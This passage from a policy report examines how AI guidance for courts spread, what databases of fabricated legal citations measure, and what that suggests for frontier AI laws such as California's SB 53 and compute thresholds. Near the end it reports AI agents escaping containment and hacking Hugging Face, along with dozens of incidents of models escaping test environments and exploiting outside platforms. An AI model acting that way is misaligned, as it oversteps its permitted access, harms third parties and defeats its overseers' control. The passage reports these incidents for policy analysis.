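Researchers who study American legislatures have better tools for detecting copying than the three-word comparisons used for the judges' guidelines, but those tools were built for longer texts. *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislation* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2014) follows ideas through bills in Congress, including the requirement to buy health insurance, which Republicans proposed in 1993 and Democrats later enacted. To save computing time, it compares two bills closely only if they share at least five ten-word sequences. Court guidance would often fail that test. Bell's phrase about witness evidence, one of the best clues to copying in Ireland, is only five words long.

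Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, used a looser filter on about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015. For each bill, they picked the 500 most similar ones and compared them using a method biologists developed to match genetic sequences. The method awards points for matching words, deducts points for mismatches and gaps, and finds the stretch of text with the highest total. They could match a passage in an Alaska bill with one in a North Carolina bill even though the article numbers differed. A changed word incurs only one penalty, so light editing lowers this score less than it lowers the three-word score.

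They also had to deal with legal boilerplate, which is the legislative version of independent agreement. Two bills may share "be it enacted by the Senate" without either drafter having seen the other's work. Linder and colleagues therefore compared the vocabulary of each match with that of 1,000 randomly chosen matches, and reduced its score if it resembled them:

adjusted score = raw score × (1 − average similarity to the random matches)

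A match with a raw score of 100 keeps 90 points if its average similarity is 0.1 but only 20 if it is 0.8. In bar opinions, this adjustment would discount the standard phrase about "relevant technology" that many states took from the Model Rules, and keep most of the score for "inexperienced or overconfident nonlawyer assistants", which Texas took from Florida.

Of roughly 225 million pairs of bills, only about 43,000 scored above 1,000. The researchers tested whether the method could find bills that a national association of legislatures had grouped by topic. Its overall score was 0.17, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gets 0.06. A simple comparison of vocabularies scored 0.15. High scores for pairs of bills were usually right, so they are good evidence of a connection. But the method missed most of the related pairs, so a low score is poor evidence that two drafters worked independently.

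Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, compared nearly 400 bills on 12 policies and found that legislatures with shorter sessions, lower pay and fewer staff copied more text. They suspected that money for staff was the main reason, but could not establish it. Their examples include a Missouri bill, which the governor vetoed, that cited the wrong federal statute because its sponsors had copied the mistake from an interest group's model bill. Jansa later said in Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (2022) that a copied policy is better than none, but that states lose something when they fail to adapt it.

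That model bill is relevant to courts too, because the American Bar Association and UNESCO also write texts for others to adopt. Researchers writing for LSE (2015) noted that most studies of American states had looked only at borrowing between states, and so missed the outside groups that supply the wording. The researchers compared state laws directly with interest groups' model bills.

No published study seems to apply these methods to AI guidance for courts or bar associations. The nearest is *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026), which counts the sequences of five, eight and ten words that states' guidance documents share, and separately uses a language model to find sentences with nearly the same meaning. One example compares passages from West Virginia's and Utah's guidance with a template from TeachAI, an education initiative. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*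 (2026) describes a related project that traces reused language and model-bill wording through state and federal bills.

Doing the same for courts would take little computing power. A hundred guidance documents make 4,950 pairs, far fewer than Linder and colleagues' 225 million. Collecting the sources would be harder, because a researcher would also need the versions that courts have since replaced. Establishing who wrote first would still require dated drafts and judges' own accounts, like the one Vos gave in Doha.

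## Has the guidance changed behaviour?

Even when many courts adopt guidance, it has an effect only if it reaches lawyers and litigants and they then check citations they would otherwise have left alone. Researchers have little data on whether guidance reaches people and almost none on whether it makes them check. The best figure on reach comes from Victoria, where fewer than a third of the lawyers surveyed in 2025 had read their Supreme Court's guidelines. Arguments about whether guidance makes people check mostly rely on the number of court decisions that mention fabricated citations, which depends on much more than how carefully people check.

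### Charlotin's database

The usual source for that number is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list of court decisions from around the world kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who teaches at the business school HEC Paris. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone relied on material AI had invented. He also includes some where AI use was unconfirmed, which he calls a judgment call. The list leaves out fake citations that no court discussed.

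Charlotin's database of AI hallucinations in legal filings has grown quickly. It had 129 cases from 12 countries around May 2025, soon after it began (The Decoder, *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*), 719 by January 2026 (Social Science Space, *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents*, 2026), and 2,334 on 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

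The legal software company Vaquill (2026) analysed the data file on 12 October, when the list had 2,184 decisions. The United States accounted for 1,492 of them, or 68%. People without lawyers were responsible for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' entries numbered 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date.

The American share partly reflects access, since Charlotin says his coverage is strongest where court records are easiest to get. National lists, such as Macintosh Zheng's for Canada, help fill the gaps. The barrister Matthew Lee knew of two or three British cases in February 2025 and had listed 100 by October 2026, including suspected and disputed ones. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) attributes 64% of them to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear.

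Lawyers make up 39% of the American entries, about twice their share in Britain. This does not mean that British lawyers are more careful, because nearly half of Lee's entries come from the Employment Tribunal and the First-tier Tribunal, where many people appear without a lawyer. Lee warned that his figures cannot be used to compare error rates.

The growth may have stopped. Charlotin's list has 462 decisions from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth so far. He attributes this largely to better AI models. He told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered".

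Some of the fall is probably due to delays in adding decisions to the list. On 17 May the list had 1,455 decisions. If the second quarter's decisions came at an even pace, the November figures imply that the list now has about 1,630 decisions dated up to 17 May, so Charlotin must have added roughly 175 of them later. That is about twice the gap of 86 between the first and third quarters. Decisions also trail the filings they discuss, by almost four months in *Mata*. The list is therefore better evidence that growth has levelled off than that fabricated citations are disappearing.

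### What the count measures

A fabricated citation reaches the database only after several other things have happened:

listed decisions = filings × share with a fake citation × share that someone notices × share that a judge writes about × share that Charlotin finds

Guidance aims to lower the share of filings that contain a fake citation, but most of the other factors that determine how many cases are listed have probably been rising. If a rule halved that share, but someone noticed three in ten of these filings instead of one in ten, the list would still grow by half even though the rule had worked.

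People without lawyers, who are the most likely to end up on the list, are filing more cases. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that their share of American federal civil cases not involving prisoners rose from 14.1% in the 2022 financial year to 20.6% in 2025. More of them also seem to be drafting with AI. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites a sample of 1,600 federal complaints in which detection software flagged about 1% of the text as AI-generated in 2023 and about 18% in 2026. Such software makes mistakes, but a constant rate of false alarms would not produce that rise.

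Fabricated citations have also become easier to notice. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for checking citations from the non-profit Free Law Project, and Charlotin has built his own checker. Judges and opposing lawyers who have read about *Mata* know what to look for, and readers now send Charlotin cases he might have missed.

Better detection mostly exposes the crudest errors. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested whether AI systems could find errors planted in excerpts from real appeal briefs. The best system reliably caught cases that did not exist, but it found only 52.8% of wrong page references. If lawyers respond to the rules by deleting fake cases and leaving misdescribed real ones, the number of detected errors will fall faster than the actual number. Courts already recognise both kinds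 of error, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) calls the misdescribed real cases "trickier".

The software has also changed, for reasons unrelated to court rules. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight versions of ChatGPT, each once the free default, and checked more than 8,000 citations. The fabricated share fell from around 25% with early models to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. A court that issued its rule in 2024 could have seen more fake citations the following year because its litigants' chatbot had got worse. The study did not test the 2026 models that Charlotin credits for the recent decline, so its results do not contradict him.

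### The São Paulo study

Wider counts of AI disputes share these problems. *Beyond Regulation* (Assunção, 2025) reports on 500 court and administrative cases about AI that researchers at the University of São Paulo collected and coded by hand for country, court, year and main issue. The cases came from 39 countries, according to Capital Brief.

The largest group of cases, 92, concerned the legal profession, ahead of 56 on intellectual property and 49 on governments' use of AI. Cases about the profession rose from three in 2021 to 32 in 2024, according to the Press Council of South Africa's copy of *Beyond regulation*. The three from 2021 predate ChatGPT's release, so the category must include more than citations invented by chatbots.

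*Visible to the Court* (2026), a later study of American federal court opinions, classed 217 of the AI-related matters (27%) as concerning AI in legal proceedings. The share in the São Paulo collection was 18%, but the two samples differ too much for the gap to show a trend. Both studies also cover only disputes that produced a written decision, so they don't measure how many lawyers read a rule and checked their work.

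### What surveys add

Surveys can reach people who never appear in a court decision. The best designed, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), covers American federal judges. It surveyed a random sample of 502 judges, drawn from the researchers' list of 1,738 in proportion to the four main types of judge. A short questionnaire emailed in December 2025 received 112 replies, a response rate of 22.3%.

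More than 60% of the judges who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%. One in five formally banned AI in their chambers, a third permitted it, and about a quarter had no official policy. Nearly half said that court administrators had not offered them training.

With 112 replies from a random sample, the margin of error on the 60% figure is about nine percentage points. The 390 judges who did not answer create more uncertainty. The share of the full sample that had used AI would be 14% if none of them had used it and 91% if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but judges interested in AI may have been more inclined to reply, as Jaitley and colleagues acknowledged. Only six of the replies came from appeals judges.

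The survey describes well who uses AI but gives little evidence of how policies affect that use. A judge who distrusts AI will probably ban it in chambers and also avoid it personally, so lower use under a ban would not show that the ban reduced it.

Surveys of lawyers have mostly asked about tools and attitudes. Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, cites one in which generative AI use among legal professionals rose from 14% to 26% in a year, while nearly half of law firm respondents reported no AI policy and most had had no training. In Florida, 79% of the bar members who answered a survey wanted very strict regulation, according to *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), but that doesn't show whether they knew the existing rules. The Victorian survey comes closest to measuring awareness, though a lawyer could have known about the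 duty to check citations without reading the guidelines.

Few respondents to UNESCO's survey reported having guidelines or training at work. The survey ran from September 2023 to April 2024 and drew 563 people in 96 countries, including judges, prosecutors, lawyers, civil servants and researchers, according to Portulans Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian Courts* (2025). That averages fewer than six people per country, too few to compare countries. The survey is still a useful baseline because it ended before most of the guidance appeared. Repeating it would show how far guidance has spread, but not whether people follow it.

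Even perfect awareness might not prevent errors. Williams examined New York's rules and found that they keep prescribing careful human review without evidence of how often it works. He suggested measuring how often people accept correct AI output and how often they catch incorrect output. A verification duty depends on the second rate, which nobody has measured for legal work. Checking what is on the page also can't catch some errors, such as the omission of the most important precedent from a brief.

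### Comparing courts with and without a rule

No published study appears to compare the number of fabricated citations in courts with and without a rule, or before and after a court adopted one. Writers tend to cite the rules alongside the worldwide total of cases. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), for example, lists rules and proposals in California and Texas and adds, "Yet the cases keep growing". But the Californian rule it cites governs courts' own use of AI and places no duty on people who file documents, and the Texas measure was still a proposal, so neither could have reduced the number of fake citations in filings.

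The staggered dates of adoption offer a better test, known as difference-in-differences. A researcher would compare the change in a court that adopted a rule with the change over the same period in a court that did not. These invented figures show the number of briefs with a fake citation per 10,000 filed:

| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court that adopts a rule | 10 | 30 | +20 |
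| Court without a rule | 10 | 40 | +30 |

Looking only at the first court, a critic would say that the rule failed, because fake citations tripled. The comparison suggests that the rule prevented ten per 10,000, since without it the first court would probably have followed the second. With many courts and months, the same idea becomes an equation:

rate in a court in a given month = the court's usual level + that month's general level + effect of the rule, if one is in force + chance

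Measuring each court against its own usual level accounts for lasting differences, such as a high share of litigants without lawyers. Measuring it against the general level that month accounts for changes that affect all courts, such as a new version of ChatGPT. Courts that adopt a rule late can serve as comparisons until they do, but courts that already have one make poor comparisons because its effect may still be growing or fading.

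A researcher should not take the rate of fake citations from Charlotin's list, because a rule may lead judges to look harder for them, which would make the rule appear to cause them. It would be better to collect the briefs and run every citation through the same checker, whether or not a judge noticed a problem.

*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* shows how to test such a result. It estimates how much generative AI raised the share of cases brought without lawyers in 89 federal districts, using prisoners' cases as a comparison. Repeating the estimate as if the change had come in earlier years, between 2008 and 2020, gave shifts of −1.7 to +2.4 percentage points, against +4.6 for the real period. Allowing for a trend that began before 2022 lowered the main estimate from 6.6 to 5.7 points. A study of court rules would need the same checks, because courts do not adopt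 rules at random. A court that acts just after a run of bad cases would probably see fewer the next year even without a rule.

Standing orders by individual American judges largely avoid that problem. Federal trial courts usually assign cases by lot, so chance decides whether a lawyer in Dallas appears before a judge who has an AI order or one who doesn't. But the same lawyers appear before both, and someone who starts checking citations for one judge will probably check them for all. Comparing the judges would then show no effect, even if the order had improved everyone's habits. Comparing distant courts reduces this spillover but brings back the problem of courts choosing when to act. Because guidance and news about *Mata* have spread so widely, few courts are untouched.

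Fake citations may also be too rare to study with a small sample. If one brief in 1,000 contains a fake citation, a researcher would need about 47,000 briefs with a rule and 47,000 without to have a good chance of detecting a rule that halved the rate. Detecting a cut of a quarter would take about 220,000 in each group. Federal courts together receive enough filings, but most single courts do not.

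Charlotin already records the court, date and type of party, which is enough for a rough test now. If better models explain the decline in 2026, cases should fall everywhere, including among people without lawyers. If rules explain it, cases should fall mainly among lawyers in courts that have adopted a rule. The test would take days instead of years, but it would not be conclusive, because detection could still differ between courts.

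### Failure, or grounds for punishment?

One argument that guidance failed is that American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024, when the American Bar Association issued Opinion 512, to 207 in 2025. Some judges also doubt that mild penalties work. Liu and colleagues quote a federal court in Indiana that found lesser sanctions "insufficient to deter the conduct".

These figures show that guidance did not stop lawyers from filing fake citations. Nobody knows how many there would have been without it, so it may still have made a difference. Bar opinions were never likely to help people without lawyers, who account for 59% of the American entries.

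On the more favourable reading, guidance gave courts a clear basis for punishing people who file invented material. American experience gives this limited support, because judges could already punish lawyers for doing so. The Fifth Circuit, for example, dropped its proposed AI certificate in 2024 and still fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* in February 2026. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) cites that ruling and *Mata* as evidence that existing duties are enough. It also notes that courts have declined to impose sanctions where they could not establish bad faith, as in *United States v. Cohen*. A required certificate would help most in such cases.

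Courts do not always punish lawyers even when they can. By Vaquill's count, only 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction, and 158 include a payment, with a median of $3,000. Others end in a warning. In a more severe case, *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit in June 2026 suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months and required their firm to certify its filings for two years.

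Published guidance has mattered more outside the United States. It helped the English judges in *Ayinde* set out what lawyers should have known, and its absence counted in the defendant's favour in the Irish case of *Guerin*. Both examples concern what courts can do after a false citation appears. A rule that works this way may add to Charlotin's list, since judges who punish more people will write more decisions about them.

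## What does this suggest for rules on advanced AI?

Voluntary texts written by AI companies have also moved towards law. In September 2023, three months after Manitoba's court issued its direction, Anthropic published a policy on how it would handle dangerous abilities in its future Claude models. Other companies wrote similar policies, and three American states have since made parts of them compulsory. Unlike the first practice directions, which courts issued, the first of these texts came from the companies that the rules now bind.

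### From company policy to statute

Researchers call such a policy a frontier safety framework. In it, a developer publishes the risks it tests for in its most capable models and what it will do if they appear. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, says it introduced the idea in 2023.

| Date | Text | Force |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Voluntary |
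| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first version | Voluntary |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Voluntary |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from a summit in Seoul | Voluntary promise to publish a framework |
| July 2025 | European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act |
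| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Binding |
| March 2026 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| December 2026 | Three bills in the US Congress | None yet |

METR's August 2024 edition compared the first three frameworks. In each one, the company described the threats it covered and when it would test its models, typically during training and before and after release. The three companies also said they intended to explore oversight by outsiders or boards, which is a much weaker promise than accepting it.

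This overlap is poor evidence that the companies copied one another, because METR looked for shared promises, not shared wording, and had itself proposed the concept. METR also offers companies example frameworks, though its *Published company policies* describes these as illustrations, not recommendations. Its role among AI companies therefore resembles the American Bar Association's among lawyers.

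Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments, and four joined later. A later edition of METR's comparison counted twelve companies with published frameworks. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the other eight signatories had published nothing, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on devices. By METR's count, about 60% of the companies that publicly promised to write a framework had published one.

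California turned the promise into law on its second attempt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, then convened a group of experts whose report recommended an approach called "trust but verify". Wiener used the group's recommendations to expand a new bill, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025). The new law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow their own frameworks.

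Frontier developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

The District Court of New South Wales bound itself to a higher court's note, including any future changes. SB 53 similarly binds a company to its framework as it changes, but the company writes the changes itself. It doesn't need anyone's approval, though it has to publish its reasons for a material change. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions, five of them since February 2026.

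California's AI safety bill made developers' promises enforceable, but amendments weakened it before it passed. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the amendments removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raised the annual revenue that makes a developer "large" from $100 million to $500 million. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the technology industry had lobbied to weaken the bill. In Victoria, by contrast, the duty to check AI output became stricter in most respects when the court made it binding.

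New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after lawmakers agreed to amend it, then signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the amendments replaced much of the text with California's but kept several of New York's own provisions.

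Concern about a patchwork of state rules helps to explain this. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* mentions concerns that developers operating nationally would face different rules in each state. New York's courts had given much the same reason for a single policy on lawyers' use of AI. Being first also mattered, as it had for New Zealand's judges, but the text that prevailed was the first to become law, though not the first to pass a legislature.

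### The bills in Congress

By 17 September 2026, 11 federal AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The proposals have since become stronger. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious proposals as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

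| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government-set standards, and liability for unintended harm to third parties |
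| Limits on the speed of progress | None reported | None reported | The government could require them |

In June, Trahan and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, proposed a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The three December bills would instead set federal minimum standards without overriding stronger state laws, so California and New York could go further.

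### An outdated number

State law on advanced AI has kept a number from a revoked executive order, much as judges copied a remark about Bing Chat that soon went out of date. President Biden's order of October 2023 told developers to report to the government on models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, meaning individual calculations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

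California's definition of a frontier model also repeats the order's wording exactly. According to the National Law Review, it covers models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". New York's first version used the same number together with a training cost above $100 million, and the final version uses California's definition.

The number is a stand-in for danger. A developer can estimate the operations before training begins, whereas nobody can measure in advance what a model will be able to do. The substitute works only while more computing reliably goes with more ability. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year (an invented rate):

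operations needed after t years = operations needed at the start × (1/2)^t

An ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take 5 × 10^25 in October 2024 and 1.25 × 10^25 in October 2026. A model could then have that ability with an eighth of the computing that triggers the law.

Something like this has happened. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of them had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as adding that many used "considerably less" and links to a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a developer rewards a model for good results. Developers have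 put more effort into that stage, so the figure would have been much less surprising without it.

Anthropic is probably still covered. California's law applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold, and Kaplan's statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having exceeded it. But the law's duties for individual frontier models don't apply to a model below the threshold, however capable it is. A company that trained only models below the threshold would not be covered at all.

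California's lawmakers and their advisers had mostly expected the opposite problem. The law firm Orrick warned in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that growing investment might push more models over the line and widen the law's scope. But the legislature did recognize, in a finding in *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation. The finding doesn't mention frontier models that fall below the line.

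The law's review procedure is weak. An earlier version of the law let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers it covers. In the final version, the state's Department of Technology recommends new definitions to the legislature every year, but lawmakers still have to pass a bill to lower the threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, poses systemic risk, and it lets the European Commission change that threshold without a new statute.

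The outdated line about Bing Chat is easier to spot than the outdated compute threshold, and it does less harm. A judge who read the line in 2025 could see that it was old, and lost at most a tip about a setting. The compute threshold still looks as precise as it did in 2023. Its failure changes who has to obey the law, and backslashN worried that it also undermines proposals for international agreements that would verify compliance by monitoring large computing clusters.

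Replacing one number with another may only postpone the problem. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's own figures. He pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit on it alone would miss any ability a model gains in that stage.

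### Six conditions compared

How far the courts' experience applies to advanced AI depends on whether the conditions that shaped it also hold there.

| Condition | Courts and bars | Developers of advanced AI | Does the lesson carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing duties | Honesty to the court, competence, Rule 11 | General law, such as negligence, and few specific duties | Mostly not |
| Failures outsiders can check | Anyone can look up a cited case | Most evidence is inside the company | Only when a model harms outsiders |
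| A body able to punish | The judge in the case, then the lawyers' regulator | State officials, under new laws | Partly |
| Number of adopters | Hundreds | Twelve companies with frameworks, three states with laws | For states, yes; for companies, no |
| Commercial rivalry | Weak | Strong | No |
| Harm that can be undone | Usually | Not in a catastrophe | Only for small incidents |

Lawyers' existing duties made court guidance on AI easier to write and less risky to drop. When the Fifth Circuit abandoned its proposed certificate on AI use, lawyers still had to check their citations. By contrast, if California repealed SB 53, no other California law would clearly require a developer to have a safety framework.

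The way courts use published guidance to judge whether someone was careful might still transfer to advanced AI. In *Ayinde*, English judges used published warnings to decide what a careful lawyer should have known. Similarly, a judge in a negligence case could treat the elements that METR found in every framework as evidence of what a careful developer does. That would give voluntary frameworks some legal weight even where no statute applies, but it would also give companies a reason to promise less in them.

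The most important difference is probably in what outsiders can see. A fabricated citation sits in a public document, and the opposing lawyer is paid to look for it. By contrast, even an inspector invited by an AI developer cannot report freely. METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions.

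Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the public cannot see what happens inside AI companies. It publishes three measures, including how much AI research is done by AI. The company also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations much the same access as its internal risk teams. That would put them closer to the position of Avianca's lawyers, who could read the brief themselves. For now, Anthropic still decides which evaluators get access.

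Outsiders notice when a model attacks them. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state did not think the hack met SB 53's reporting threshold. The law therefore did not cover the best-known failure of the kind it was meant to bring to light.

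Punishment carries over better, because three states now have enforceable laws. But the fines are small. California's maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large, and a smaller share for a bigger one. A judge can also respond within the case, for example by striking out a document, whereas the Attorney General has to bring a lawsuit. The state's own advisers now also recommend a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, as announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

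Because there are so few companies, they can respond to each other quickly. Pachocki made his proposal in November and Kaplan answered it with data within weeks, which would be impossible among 249 Canadian courts and tribunals. But one leading developer without a framework could affect everyone, whereas the consequences of one tribunal having no rule on AI stay mostly in that tribunal. With so few adopters to compare, even a careful researcher would also struggle to tell whether a framework changed anything.

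Competition had little influence on courts, but an AI company that delays a release to finish its tests may lose customers to one that does not. Rivalry also limits what companies can learn from one another. They can easily copy a published framework, but Anthropic said material was removed from METR's report to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

The last condition is the strongest reason for caution. It was acceptable for courts to learn from *Mata* because the harm was a delayed case and some wasted work. SB 53 addresses incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Waiting for such an incident to learn what a careful developer should have done would be a terrible method.

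Courts also learned from many small failures, and AI developers have small failures too. The Governor's announcement refers to dozens of incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. These incidents are the closest parallel to fabricated citations, since most did limited damage and revealed a specific fault. They are a reason to require developers to report incidents far less serious than the catastrophes the law exists to prevent.

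### Does early soft law help?

The case for starting with light rules rests on how little is known about which rules work. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma": acting too soon may entrench policies that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies produce evidence for later rules. Companies design their own safeguards because they have much of the expertise, and the state gains some power to check what they say.

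Others have made similar arguments. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents the law as a way to build evidence for future regulation without halting a useful technology. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute called mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The problems with the compute threshold support his view, since the most exact part of the law held up worst over time.

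Critics reply that companies will write rules that suit themselves. In September 2026, a coalition led by campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders asking that government, "not AI companies", set mandatory safety standards. The coalition argues in its letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) that companies decide how far voluntary transparency goes, and that outsiders cannot tell whether companies keep their own commitments. METR's experience at Anthropic supports this, even though Anthropic had invited METR in.

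A more serious worry is that weak rules could block stronger ones. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, raised this worry about a leaked federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. He thought the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and feared that passing it would use up Congress's interest in the subject. He also argued that the bill might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

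The record so far only partly supports this fear. New York's lawmakers gave up much of their own wording once California had a law, which shows how an early text can displace another. But SB 53 has not stopped California from going further. The state has since created a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors, which restores part of what the 2025 amendments took out. The November recommendations would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing. In Congress, the bills that Hashim and colleagues described in December were stronger than anything under consideration when he wrote about Anthropic's draft less than seven weeks earlier.

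Most of these are still proposals, and SB 53 may deserve little credit for them. The summer's incidents seem to have been the main reason for them, including one that the law did not require anyone to report. That weakens the claim that transparency laws provide the evidence for better laws. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Their argument will be easier to judge once the state has received a few years of reports and someone can point to a rule that changed because of one. The report discloses that one of its writers now works at Anthropic and one of its advisers at OpenAI, which does not refute the argument but will not reassure the critics.

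Who can change the rules may also matter more than whether companies or governments write them. A company framework that an outside body can reject is stricter than a government standard that only a legislature can update. SB 53 combines the weaknesses of both, since companies can revise their frameworks without approval and changing the threshold requires a new law.

### Lessons for people drafting rules

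**A usable draft is worth publishing early.** Other bodies will very probably copy it, as they copied New Zealand's draft, UNESCO's draft and SB 53. I have high confidence that early texts spread but low confidence that the best ones do, because bodies copied texts before anyone could know which ones worked. An early drafter therefore has more responsibility than the text's legal status suggests, and should mark the parts that are guesses.

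**Drafters should date every factual claim, including numbers.** Confidence is high because dating a claim adds only a few words. A statute could say that its threshold reflects the largest models of a particular month and explain what the number stands for. That would have given New York's lawmakers a reason to ask whether 10^26 still caught the models they were worried about. Some people who copy a rule will act on an obvious sign that it is old, as Queensland's drafters did.

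**Rules on advanced AI should have review dates, and the reviewer should have power to act.** The case for review dates is well supported, because Mississippi's ethics opinion still has the flaw it copied. Confidence in giving the reviewer power to act is only moderate, because a regulator who can lower a threshold can usually raise it too, and companies will lobby the regulator as they lobbied the legislature. One compromise would let a regulator widen the law's scope quickly but require a vote to narrow it. No court text offers a test of that idea.

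**Rules should state what each term requires.** Lim and Akdemir's proposal that countries explain their shared words also applies to companies. The SAFE AI Act would let the government require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" of AI research. Depending on who specifies the level, that could mean a person approving each experiment or a person reading a weekly summary. Confidence in this recommendation is moderate. Clear definitions prevent honest misunderstandings, but a government can define a term precisely and still make it narrower than readers elsewhere expect, as Brazil did with its list of low-risk uses.

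**Rules should fund the checking that rivals will not do.** Nobody inside an AI company has the opposing lawyer's role, so a rule has to create it. We are confident that this gap exists, but less confident about how to fill it. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would have independent organisations do the checking, and SAFE would use government staff. Separately, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Whoever does the checking should have at least the right METR had to say when a company has removed evidence and whether the conclusions depended on it.

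**Rules on advanced AI should have a baseline measurement before they take effect.** Nobody took one for court guidance, so its effect on fabricated citations is still unknown. New York's law starts on 1 January 2027, which leaves a few weeks to record how many incidents developers have had and how many of those outsiders learned about. A baseline would very likely help, but probably nobody will collect one in time, because the companies hold most of the figures.
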